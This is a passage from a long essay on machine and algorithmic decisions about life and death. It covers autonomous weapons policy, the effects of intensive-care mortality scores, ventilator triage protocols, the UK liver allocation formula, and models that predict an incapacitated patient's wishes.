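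When treatment is scarce, hospital decisions become more like battlefield decisions. A man who loses the last ventilator because of a triage score has not consented to the decision, and it isn't made for his benefit. The argument from answerability applies to his case with nearly its full force, and so does the reply that following a rule may save more people than letting doctors decide.

### How people react to machines that make moral decisions

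Sparrow's argument from convention depends on what people think, which psychologists can study. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and war. People disliked machines making moral decisions in all four areas, even when the decisions turned out well. This dislike was linked to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel. Bigman and Gray tried to reduce it by limiting the machine to giving advice, making it seem more able to feel, and making it seem more expert. Some of these changes showed promise, but the aversion was hard to remove.

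Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people were reluctant to use automated care because they feared it would overlook what was unusual about them. This reluctance disappeared when the AI only supported a human clinician's decision. The fear is close to the care ethicist's complaint about forms, but it can be mistaken, since a program with a patient's full history may take account of more of her circumstances than a hurried doctor does.

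Attitudes to weapons seem less stable. Horowitz (2016) found in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* that Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons when told that other countries or armed groups might be developing them. They also became much more willing to use these weapons when the purpose was to protect American forces. If people give up an objection once their own side benefits, it can hardly be a firm convention about respect for enemies.

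All this research was done before large numbers of people began asking chatbots for advice, so the levels of aversion may have changed. The studies also can't show whether the aversion is justified. People may be detecting a real moral difference, or they may be holding machines to a standard they don't apply to one another. Heyns notes that people are generally less forgiving of technological failures than of human ones. The aversion matters to hospitals whether or not it is justified, because patients who don't trust a decision may refuse to cooperate with it.

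### What governments and the Pope have accepted

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its members can act only by consensus. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, urged the members to start negotiating binding rules at a conference in Geneva that November. *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) quotes their warning that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line", which they defined as "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines".

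The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and said existing law covers the technology. The 128 member states instead told a group of experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. Three days later, Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of war beyond human control (*ICRC president*, 2026).

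Support for some kind of treaty is nevertheless broad. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 countries in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though JURIST describes them as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. These governments do not necessarily believe that a machine should never decide who dies. A country could favour a treaty that allows autonomous weapons against ships and restricts them in cities, for reasons unrelated to dignity.

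Pope Leo XIV has come closer to accepting the principle itself. His encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May 2026, forbids delegating the use of lethal force to "opaque or automated processes", as Human Rights Watch's *Vatican urges strict regulation of artificial intelligence in war* (2026) reports. PPC Land's *Pope Leo XIV's encyclical demands AI be disarmed from power and war* quotes another passage, which rules out entrusting AI with "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions". His reason is that moral judgement requires conscience, personal responsibility and recognition of the other as a person. This combines the arguments from deliberation, answerability and recognition, and the wording is broad enough to cover a hospital that switches off ventilators by rule.

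At the launch, Leo said that AI must be "disarmed" and compared this with nuclear disarmament. The Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI must be freed from logics that make it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". In August he extended the point beyond weapons. Hale's *Pope Leo XIV to the World's Governments* (2026) reports that he told an institute of public administration that "decisions concerning human life are being entrusted to machines" and called this a serious problem.

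On 30 October, before the Geneva conference, Leo said that decisions affecting life, freedom and the use of force must remain subject to "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight". This requirement is easier to meet than the encyclical's ban on entrusting such decisions to AI. A weapon that attacks unless an operator stops it might count as overseen, but the machine would still choose the target. It would be deciding subject to override, in the sense used earlier for medical systems.

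Leo also starts from a different position than the philosophers. Heyns and Sparrow assume that soldiers may sometimes kill and ask what makes killing by a machine worse. Gulf Today's *No AI algorithm can make war morally acceptable, says Pope Leo* (2026) reports that Leo calls the theory of just war outdated, so human control of the weapon would not satisfy him either. It also says that Anthropic is in a legal battle with the American military after opposing the use of its technology in lethal autonomous warfare. A company can refuse to supply such a system even if no treaty bans it, but its refusal doesn't bind its competitors.

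## Using predictions of death in intensive care, triage and transplantation

Hospitals use predictions of patients' deaths to remind doctors to talk with patients, to help decide whether to continue life support, and to determine who gets the next donated liver. An error that does little harm in the first use can be fatal in the other two.

### How a mortality score is built

Researchers take the records of past patients, note who died, and work out which early measurements went with death. APACHE II, an intensive-care score published in 1985, came from 5,815 admissions to 13 American hospitals. Staff take the worst values of 12 routine measurements, such as blood pressure and oxygen, from a patient's first 24 hours. They give points for each, and add more for age and chronic illness. The total, *A*, can run from 0 to 71. For a patient who has not just had emergency surgery, the predicted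 risk *p* of dying in hospital comes from

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −3.517 + 0.146*A* + *d*

where *d* depends on the diagnosis. For pneumonia *d* is 0, so a patient with 25 points has a predicted risk of 53 per cent. For a severe asthma attack it is −2.108, and the same 25 points give 12 per cent.

Newer models often let a computer choose the measurements. *A Systematic Review on Healthcare Analytics* describes one project that used 38,474 admissions to a Kentucky hospital and kept 15 of 40 candidate measurements. The project's best method was only slightly more accurate than a later version of APACHE.

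The 53 per cent means that about 53 of every 100 past pneumonia patients with this total died. It does not measure something inside the patient. Her doctor may know that she ran a marathon last month or has been getting steadily worse since the first day, but the total includes neither fact. Care has also improved since the early 1980s, so hospitals that use an old formula without updating it tend to overestimate the risk.

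The prediction also depends on how doctors treated those past patients. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues' *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* describes a model that predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely than others to develop complications. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals sent asthmatic patients to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed intensive care would have taken away the treatment that was protecting asthmatic patients, but somebody noticed the problem before any hospital did so.

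### Why accurate models flag so many survivors

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 intensive-care patients will die even with full treatment. A model correctly predicts 80 per cent of the deaths and 90 per cent of the survivals. It therefore flags 80 patients who will die and 90 who would live with full treatment. More than half of the 170 patients it flags would live, because there are nine times as many survivors as deaths.

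Now suppose that doctors withdraw treatment from everyone the model flags, and all 170 die.

| | All patients keep treatment | Doctors withdraw it from flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the 170 flagged | 80 | 170 |
| Deaths among the 830 not flagged | 20 | 20 |
| Total deaths | 100 | 190 |
| Share of deaths that the model caught | 80% | 89% |
| Share of survivors that it cleared | 90% | 100% |

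Deaths have almost doubled, yet the model appears more accurate. An auditor who reads the second column will conclude that it never wrongly predicts a death, because the 90 people whose survival would have shown otherwise have died. If the developers then retrain the model on these records, it will assign similar patients an even higher probability of death.

Doctors were making this error long before they had software. After a cardiac arrest, they often withdraw life support because they expect severe brain damage. Elmer and colleagues estimated in 2016 that about 2,300 Americans a year die because doctors do this within the first three days, and that nearly 1,500 of them might have recovered well enough to function. European guidelines now recommend that doctors wait at least 72 hours and rely on more than one kind of test. A score adds the risk that every hospital using it will make the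 same mistake about the same kind of patient.

A prediction of death can be self-fulfilling if it leads doctors to withdraw treatment. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing a model where doctors rarely withdraw treatment, or by hiding its predictions from the treating doctors until the outcome is known. Anyone considering a model for withdrawal decisions should ask whether its developers used either method.

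### Prompting a conversation

If the 170 flags lead only to a conversation, the 90 mistakes do much less harm, because a patient who turns out to have years to live has only spent half an hour telling her doctor what matters to her.

The best evidence comes from cancer clinics. Manz and colleagues ran a trial with 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients at the University of Pennsylvania and published the first results in 2020. A model estimated each patient's risk of dying within six months. Clinicians received weekly emails comparing how often they and their colleagues talked with patients about their goals. They also received a list of up to six patients with a risk of at least 10 per cent, and text reminders on the day of the appointment. Clinicians held these conversations at 15.2 per cent of visits with high-risk patients, compared with 3.6 per cent without the prompts.

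A longer follow-up in 2023 found that, among patients who died, about 7.5 per cent of those in the prompted group had chemotherapy or similar treatment in their last two weeks, against 10.4 per cent of the others. The prompts did not clearly change how many entered a hospice or died in hospital. Because clinicians received the predictions together with the reminders and comparisons, the trial can't show how much the predictions contributed.

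Later trials also suggest that the effect of a prediction depends a good deal on what accompanies it. Takvorian and colleagues (2024) studied 4,450 high-risk patients and found a marginal increase in conversations when clinicians saw how they compared with their colleagues and patients filled in a questionnaire beforehand. Neither measure had a clear effect alone. In a trial by Parikh and colleagues (2025), clinics referred patients with advanced cancer to palliative care when an algorithm identified them, unless the oncologist objected. Over four in ten of these patients saw a palliative specialist, compared with fewer than one in eight in the other clinics.

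An older trial suggests that giving doctors predictions has very little effect by itself. SUPPORT, published in 1995, gave doctors in five American hospitals daily survival estimates for seriously ill patients, and had a nurse pass on patients' wishes. This improved neither the timing of decisions about resuscitation nor the time patients spent in intensive care.

This is the easiest use to defend in care ethics, because the software helps with noticing, Tronto's first phase of care, and a person still has to do the rest. But the model misses 20 of the 100 patients who die, so a clinic shouldn't let its doctors assume that anyone not on the list can wait. Most high-risk patients in the first trial still had no recorded conversation, and a prompt doesn't give a doctor the half-hour to have one.

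### Advising on withdrawal of life support

In the late 1980s René Chang and colleagues developed the Riyadh Intensive Care Program, which tracked each patient's APACHE II score and organ failures daily and flagged the patients it predicted would die. According to reports of early tests, none of the flagged patients survived. When British doctors took an interest in the program in the 1990s, the press portrayed it as a computer that chose who should die, while its defenders said it only gave doctors another piece of information.

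Doctors at Guy's Hospital in London tested it on about 3,600 patients and reported the results in 1994. The program flagged only a minority of those who died, and a few of the people it flagged survived. The survivors should not have surprised anybody. If 100 flagged patients have all died, the true survival rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, because

(1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

and a run of 100 deaths would therefore happen by luck about one time in 20. Ruling out a survival rate of even 0.1 per cent takes some 3,000 such patients, all of whom must have kept their treatment.

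*Ethical and social implications of approaching death prediction in humans* argues that hardly anyone would want invasive treatment to continue for a patient who was certain to die soon, and that clinical scores are precise enough in the most severe cases to guide its withdrawal. This seems right for those cases, where the score usually confirms what the doctors and family can already see, but disputes tend to arise over less severe ones.

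Rebecca Weintraub Brendel, who directs Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics, discusses a survival chance below 5 per cent in Harvard Gazette's *It’s inoperable cancer. Should AI make call about what happens next?* (2025). Brendel says the figure alone does not tell doctors what they ought to do. They might well fight for those odds after a violent assault on someone who was healthy that morning. A person who has been ill for years may have said that she has had a wonderful life and doesn't want to go through this again. The prediction could be equally accurate for both patients. (If neither can speak, doctors also have to work out what they would have wanted, which is a separate problem.)

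Brendel thinks AI could improve the forecast itself, and care ethicists have no reason to object. A daughter who is deciding whether to agree to another operation on her father deserves a better estimate than one doctor's memory of similar cases. When the estimate leaves real doubt, doctors can agree with the family to continue treatment for, say, five days and then reassess. By then they can see how the patient is responding, which no score from the first 24 hours can include.

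### Ranking patients when ventilators are scarce

Waiting five days is harder when another patient needs the ventilator. In 2020 many American states and hospitals wrote or revised protocols for choosing between patients. Most relied on SOFA, a score that gives each of six organ systems, such as the lungs and kidneys, 0 to 4 points depending on how badly it is failing. In an influential version from the University of Pittsburgh, patients with fewer than 6 SOFA points got 1 priority point, those with 6 to 8 got 2, and so on up to 4. Patients with illnesses likely to shorten their lives got additional points. Those with the lowest totals had the highest priority.

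The bands could work against people with chronic illnesses. Suppose a woman has 5 SOFA points because of her pneumonia, and another 3 because long-standing kidney disease raises her usual level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Her total of 8 puts her in the second band, behind a man with equally severe pneumonia but no kidney disease.

Ashana and colleagues (2021) examined records from 27 hospitals and found that SOFA overestimated Black patients' risk of death. A typical protocol would have wrongly kept about 9 per cent of them out of the highest-priority group. Kidney disease is more common among Black Americans, and leaving creatinine, a marker of kidney function, out of the score reduced the error.

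SOFA was also a poor predictor of death among patients with COVID-19, the disease that had caused the shortage. Raschke and colleagues (2021) studied 675 ventilated patients with COVID-19 pneumonia. In a randomly chosen pair of one patient who died and one who survived, the patient who died had the higher score about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Age alone did better, at 66 per cent. A hospital that ranked these patients by SOFA would have saved few more lives than one that used a lottery, though its ranking would have looked precise.

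Disabled people objected to some protocols more directly. In April 2020, after a federal civil rights complaint, Alabama withdrew a 2010 plan that named severe intellectual disability as a possible reason to deny a patient a ventilator. Under guidance published in England in March 2020, doctors were to assess adults on a nine-point frailty scale when considering intensive care. People who need help with daily tasks score as frail on this scale, including healthy 30-year-olds with cerebral palsy. Within days, the guideline's publisher said that doctors should not use the scale for younger people or those with stable long-term disabilities.

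American hospitals rarely had to apply these rankings formally, so the evidence about who would have lost out under them comes mostly from old records and simulations. This evidence shows that SOFA was a poor choice, but not that every score would be. A protocol could use a score designed for the disease, check its accuracy in each group of patients, and choose by lottery between patients whose scores are close.

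New York's 2015 guidelines gave the choice to a triage officer or committee with no part in the patient's treatment. This leaves the bedside doctor free to stay on the patient's side, although it may seem the opposite of what care ethicists want, since the person who decides never meets the patient. The woman with kidney disease can more easily trust a doctor who argues for her than one who is also comparing her with the man in the next bed. This helps her only if the officer listens when her doctor says that her creatinine has been high for ten years.

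### How the UK offers livers

The most developed use of such predictions is in organ transplantation. Since March 2018, the United Kingdom has offered most livers from donors who die by brain-stem criteria first to an adult chosen by a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score.

The designers first had to decide what the formula should achieve. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that the health service considered three goals, each of which would lead to a different person being chosen. The figures in this invented example are expected years of life within the next five years.

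| Patient | Without a transplant | With this liver | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Beth | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Carol | 4.0 | 4.8 | 0.8 |

Amir gets the liver if it should go to the person in greatest need, and Carol gets it if it should go where it will last longest. The UK chose the third goal, benefit, so Beth is first. Each goal puts a different patient first even when every prediction is right, so no amount of data could have settled which goal to choose.

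*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues) describes how statisticians built one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. The score is the difference between the two predictions. The statisticians then simulated the results on patients whose data they had not used to build the models.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists 16 facts about the patient that go into the score, including age, type of disease, several blood tests, fluid in the abdomen and, for cancer patients, the number and size of tumours. Another six facts concern the donor or the match, such as the donor's age and cause of death. Patients in the most urgent categories come first. For most remaining livers, a computer picks one of two lists at random. It has a 90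 per cent chance of picking the list of people with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, who are ranked by score. Otherwise the liver goes to the list of people with less common conditions, who are ranked by waiting time.

Doctors can override an offer only by refusing it. A surgeon may refuse a liver on behalf of the patient named in the offer, but may not accept it for another patient on the ward.

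### Who lost out

The formula counts only the next five years because the designers lacked good data for longer periods. A 30-year-old who might live another 40 years with a new liver gets credit for five at most. A patient group warned in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that this would undervalue transplants for younger people.

Among people assessed at Scotland's transplant unit, standard scores of disease severity did not differ by age. The formula nevertheless predicted that a typical patient aged 60 or over would live 263 days without a transplant and 1,599 days with one. For a typical patient aged 25 to 49, it predicted 861 days without a transplant and 1,573 with one. The typical benefit score was almost twice as high for the older patients (1,317) as for the younger ones (706).

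The second figure in each pair hardly changes with age. As Narayanan and colleagues point out, predicted survival after a transplant is about four and a half years for most groups, so it barely affects the ranking. The formula mostly measures how soon people will die without a new liver, although its designers meant it to count survival after the transplant too.

A health service could reasonably help the older patients first on the grounds that they are in more danger, but this service had described a different policy. If people choose need as the goal, they can debate it openly. Here, need took priority as a side effect of how long the researchers had followed their patients.

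In 2023, *The Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who discovered the score by accident and found that even her liver doctors knew little about it. She had no way to appeal, and when she asked the health service for an explanation, it repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She used a web calculator built by an outside surgeon and data scientist to work out how the formula treated her. NHS figures from the same year, reported in TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm*, showed that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60.

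One hepatologist told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 by other routes. These figures disprove the hepatologist's claim but don't address the complaint that younger people have to be much sicker to get the same score.

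Cancer patients lost out for a different reason. Attia, Rowe and colleagues' *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023) pointed out that adding liver cancer to a patient's record made the formula predict a longer life without a transplant, which makes no clinical sense. The designers had built separate models for people with and without cancer, from different sets of patients, so neither model looked wrong on its own. Narayanan and colleagues report that cancer patients rarely got livers through the score during the first three years.

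Other people lost out because the formula did not account for what was wrong with them. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by patient groups, one patient describes being hardly able to sleep, work or wash because of severe itching. Itching is not one of the formula's 22 inputs. This patient was on the list ranked by waiting time and waited two years.

### What the health service changed

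NHS Blood and Transplant revised the formula's estimates in October 2022, mainly to correct the error about cancer. In May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was already in hospital. It has also given priority to people whose long-term liver disease suddenly causes other organs to fail, starting with a pilot in 2021. According to the British Liver Trust (2024), many of them are young adults, and 70 per cent had been dying within 28 days. They now come ahead of patients ranked by the benefit score.

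The five-year limit proved harder to change. An official review began in 2025, and PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response from a charity for people with a scarring disease of the bile ducts, describes the review's draft recommendations. The new score would start from need, include quality of life if researchers can find a good way to measure it, and no longer use age without adjustment. Patients could calculate their own scores and appeal against their priority. The charity was dismayed that the service had still not made some changes it had agreed to more than five years earlier. That December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, one of the critics who had exposed the cancer error, would help lead its implementation.

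The scheme's overall results are respectable. Deaths on the waiting list fell in its first two years, and survival after transplants did not get worse. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* shows a less impressive longer record. Before 2018, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent. The pandemic may explain some of the bad years, and the move from regional to national sharing may explain some of the good ones. The review also reports that an untested software change in September 2019 affected which patients received offers over eight days.

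The score is not used to allocate livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. The nearest transplant centre usually gets the first offer, and its doctors choose the patient. These livers made up about a quarter of the transplants in the review. PSC Support calls them a lifeline because doctors could give them to patients who had not been offered a liver through the score. Using both methods seems better than using either alone, provided that somebody checks which patients the doctors choose.

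Changing a formula doesn't always have a lasting effect. The United States revised its own liver score partly because the old one had underestimated how ill women were. HCPLive (2026) reports that women got more offers at first, but that their chances relative to men's later returned to their earlier level. Surgeons often refuse a liver that is too big for a small patient, and a better score doesn't solve that problem.

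A rule that uses no statistics can do the same harm. On 2 December 2026 NHS Blood and Transplant announced that urgently ill children would move ahead of adults for suitable adult hearts. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that such children had been waiting up to five times as long as urgent adults, because the old rule put them behind adults in the queue. Doctors and parents could see the fault in that rule by reading it, whereas Meredith needed a web calculator to see the problem in her case.

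### The case for scores, and what they can't explain

These faults have to be compared with how doctors decide without a score. In 1995 Cook and colleagues described 12 imaginary patients to 1,361 Canadian intensive-care staff and asked how much treatment each should get. More than half the respondents chose the same level of care for only one patient. In eight cases, over a tenth chose the most aggressive option and over a tenth chose the least aggressive, so a patient's survival may depend on who is on duty.

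Judgement can also be prejudiced. When dialysis machines were scarce in the early 1960s, a committee in Seattle chose patients partly by their jobs, churchgoing and standing in the community. Gaps in access today are less blatant. McNulty's *Insurance, Region, and Ethnicity Drive Gaps in Liver Transplant Access* (2026) reports that people on Medicaid make up 24.7 per cent of those listed for liver transplants in states that have expanded the program, but 0.2 per cent at two large Texas centres. Much of this difference reflects who has insurance, and a score cannot help patients who are not on the list.

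Researchers in Toronto have tried using AI at that earlier stage. UHN's *AI for Transplant Decision-Making* describes a simulated selection committee in which language models play the surgeon, the social worker and other members. Tested on data from about 8,400 candidates, it predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether a transplant would bring a survival benefit at one year. Around nine in ten recipients survive the first year anyway, which makes that accuracy less striking. The real outcomes also came only from people whom human committees had accepted. Nobody knows how rejected candidates would have done with a new liver, so the test can't show whether the AI would correct the committees' mistakes or repeat them.

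The argument for consistency is strongest where patients compete for the same thing. Liver offers come at night, each centre has 45 minutes to respond, and no doctor knows every patient on the list. Lazarus (2026) argues in *AI in organ transplantation should assist, not decide* that allocation should stay accountable to people. But a formula can rank the patients while people remain accountable for it, and that may be the best arrangement available.

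Care ethicists reply that a number can inform a decision but is not enough to explain it to a family. If a man dies while waiting for a liver, his daughter may ask why he did not get one. Telling her that he scored 1,290 and somebody else scored 1,310 would be accurate, but it wouldn't explain why the difference should have mattered. A doctor could tell her that the country gives each liver to the person expected to gain the most time over five years, explain why the calculation stops at five, and say who made that choice and how to challenge it. She might still be angry, but she would know what she was objecting to.

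A doctor's hunch is often no easier to justify than a score. "I didn't think he was strong enough" may hide a prejudice that a published formula would expose. The care-ethical point is that somebody who understands the decision, and has some responsibility for it, must speak to the daughter. This doesn't favour doctors over formulas in general.

Consistency matters less when doctors are considering whether to stop treatment and nobody else needs the bed. Two patients with the same score may rightly get different treatment because they want different things. That can't happen once a program's recommendations have gradually become the decisions.

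### Signs that a score has become a verdict

*When Medical AI Works Well* (De Melo-Martín, 2026) describes how such a drift can happen. A doctor may have to justify departing from a recommendation but not following it. If the patient does badly, a doctor who departed from the recommendation looks reckless, while one who followed it can share the blame with the hospital and the vendor. A hospital that asks for written reasons only when doctors disagree with a score encourages them to agree.

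Hospitals can also look for the effect in their own records. Suppose the software flags patients whose predicted risk of death is above 90 per cent. Patients at 89 and 91 per cent are almost equally ill, so doctors who weigh each case should stop treatment about equally often for both. If they stop it for 30 per cent of patients at 89 and 75 per cent of those at 91, the flag is causing much of the difference.

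There could be an innocent explanation. The flag may have prompted conversations, as it was meant to in the cancer trials, and patients or families may have said that they had had enough. The notes should show whether this happened. They might record that a man had told his wife he never wanted to live on a machine, or that he had stopped responding after the third day. If the score is the only reason in the notes, or if doctors stopped treatment within an hour of the flag and before the family arrived, they based the decision on the score alone.

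A hospital could also ask families, some weeks later, why treatment ended. The wording they remember is evidence of whether a prediction informed the decision or replaced it. "The doctor said his lungs weren't recovering and asked what he would have wanted" suggests that the prediction informed the decision, while "They said he was at 94 per cent" suggests that the prediction replaced it.

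## Predicting a silent patient's wishes and assessing capacity to choose death

When a doctor asks a man's wife what he would have wanted, she has to predict his choice. Researchers have measured how often relatives get this right, and some think a computer could do better. A few people also want software to judge whether somebody who asks for help to die has the mental capacity to make that choice.

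### The surrogate's task

A surrogate, usually a relative, makes medical decisions for a patient who can no longer make them. Most American states tell surrogates to use "substituted judgment", which means choosing what the patient would have chosen rather than what the surrogate thinks best. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question (what would the patient have decided?) and a moral claim (others ought to act on the answer). Even a perfect prediction would settle only the factual question.

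The usual figure for surrogates' accuracy, 68 per cent, comes from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review of 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. In one of the studies, researchers asked patients to imagine being in a coma after a major stroke, on a breathing machine and unlikely to wake, and to say whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped. The surrogates had to guess the patients' answers separately. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

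Later research has found similar results. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports median agreement of 71 per cent, but it includes a study of 50 pairs in which those who had talked beforehand did much better, so it would be premature to tell families that talking is useless. In *I Wish I Knew*, 41.8 per cent of older people were wrong about how much it mattered to their partner to choose where to die.

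Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, who also wrote the 2006 review, described a formula for predicting patients' wishes in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). The formula, a single rule based on opinion surveys, predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. It matched patients' answers in 78.5 per cent of cases.

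The formula tied with the families on the scenarios used to test it, where surrogates scored 78.4 per cent. The surrogates' lower figure of 68 per cent covers a wider set of scenarios, so the ten-point gap between it and the formula's score does not show that the formula was more accurate. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest that the test scenarios were easier than the ones they left out, since many involved familiar situations such as a coma. The tie is still striking, because the formula contained no information about the patient as a person.

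### Why accuracy needs a baseline

If 70 per cent of patients would refuse a treatment, a program that always predicts "refuse" is right 70 per cent of the time. Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000) tested this kind of prediction in *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices*. They asked 401 older outpatients about four treatments in nine imaginary illnesses, and asked each patient's chosen surrogate to predict the answers. The surrogates were no more accurate than a model that predicted the most common answer for every patient.

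Two predictors with the same accuracy can also make very different mistakes. Suppose that 70 of 100 patients would refuse treatment that could keep them alive, and 30 would want it. The table compares always guessing refusal with surrogates who correctly predict the wishes of 70 per cent of each group.

| | Always guess "refuse" | Surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Would refuse, and doctors withhold treatment | 70 | 49 |
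| Would refuse, but doctors treat them | 0 | 21 |
| Want treatment, and get it | 0 | 21 |
| Want treatment, but doctors withhold it | 30 | 9 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |

Following the constant guess would let 30 people die who wanted to live, compared with nine if doctors followed the surrogates. Keeping someone alive for months against their wishes is also a serious harm, but doctors can end it by stopping treatment, whereas death is irreversible. A hospital offered a predictor should therefore ask how often it is wrong in each direction and how much better it does than always guessing the most common answer.

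### From survey averages to a simulated patient

Shalowitz and colleagues imagined a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD, severe Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia. If surveys showed that 90 per cent of similar men would refuse antibiotics in his position, his doctor would have strong evidence that he would refuse them too. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into a formal proposal in 2014. Their patient preference predictor would be a statistical model built on large surveys of people's characteristics and the treatment they would want in various situations.

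Lamanna and Byrne (2018), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Augment Medical Decision Making?*, proposed replacing the surveys with health records and social media. Suppose brain cancer has taken away a woman's speech, and a risky operation might restore it. Their "autonomy algorithm" would learn from patients who faced a similar operation but could still say what they wanted. If the woman had once "liked" a group that campaigns for assisted dying, and patients with such likes tended to prefer comfort care, the algorithm would take that into account.

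Lamanna and Byrne also warn that an algorithm trained on treatment records can present doctors' advice as the patients' own preference. In one study of men with prostate cancer, the best predictor of treatment was the kind of doctor they had seen. Men referred to urologists mostly chose surgery, and men referred to radiation oncologists mostly chose radiotherapy.

Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, built a program with a different purpose. METHAD recommends whether to go ahead with a treatment, and what the patient wants is only one of its considerations. Staff enter 20 facts about the case, together with the patient where possible. The facts go into a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of concepts joined by weighted links. For example, being able to consent raises the value of "autonomy", while an expected drop in quality of life lowers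 the value of "non-maleficence" (avoiding harm). At each step the program recalculates the value *a* of every concept *i* from the concepts *j* that influence it:

*a*ᵢ = *S*(Σⱼ *w*ⱼᵢ *a*ⱼ)

Here *w*ⱼᵢ is the weight of the link from *j* to *i*, and *S* is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The program repeats the calculation until the values settle. A final value near 0 means strong opposition to the treatment, and one near 1 means strong support. To set the weights, the program started from random guesses and repeatedly recombined those whose results came closest to the solutions given for its training cases.

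Anyone can inspect the map and dispute a weight, which is an advantage over most learned models. But Meier and colleagues say they based it on four widely taught principles of medical ethics (doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy, and justice) partly because the factors involved recur from case to case and can be expressed as numbers, and they then left out justice. Care ethics would have been much harder to program, because the fact that matters may be a promise the patient made to her brother, which no list of 20 inputs would include.

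In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed the most individualized approach, which is to train a language model further on one person's material, such as emails, medical records and interviews. The patient's family or doctors could then ask this "digital psychological twin" what the patient would have wanted. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* opens with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped at home. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state, and her husband and parents disagree strongly about whether she would want to go on living.

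### The tests so far

As of April 2026, when Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues replied to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, nobody had completed and formally tested such a twin. The nearest thing is a simpler machine-learning model. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Georg Starke and colleagues used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict who would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One version used demographic facts, another used what a health record would probably contain, and a third added richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted these wishes better than the participants' partners did, and the best result was 70.6 per cent.

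The model is a real but modest improvement on a program that always answers "yes". *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* reports that 65.2 per cent of people in a similar sample from the same Swiss survey wanted resuscitation, so such a program would have been right about 65 per cent of the time. The model makes roughly 16 per cent fewer mistakes than that.

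The Swiss survey also found that only 9.3 per cent of respondents correctly estimated how often a 70-year-old survives resuscitation outside a hospital, and that people who overestimated survival were more likely to want resuscitation. A predictor could therefore be exactly right about what a man said he wanted and still pass on his misunderstanding. His wife might reasonably discount his answer if she knew he was picturing resuscitation as shown in a television drama.

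Earp and colleagues are more hopeful about language models because of a study that used two-hour interviews to simulate 1,052 people. The simulations matched people's survey answers 85 per cent as well as the people themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later. Earp and colleagues treat this as accuracy of about 85 per cent, but if people repeated 80 per cent of their own answers, the simulations would have matched only 68 per cent. The questions also weren't about medical treatment. *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* gives a more sceptical assessment of such simulations and reports five systematic distortions in them.

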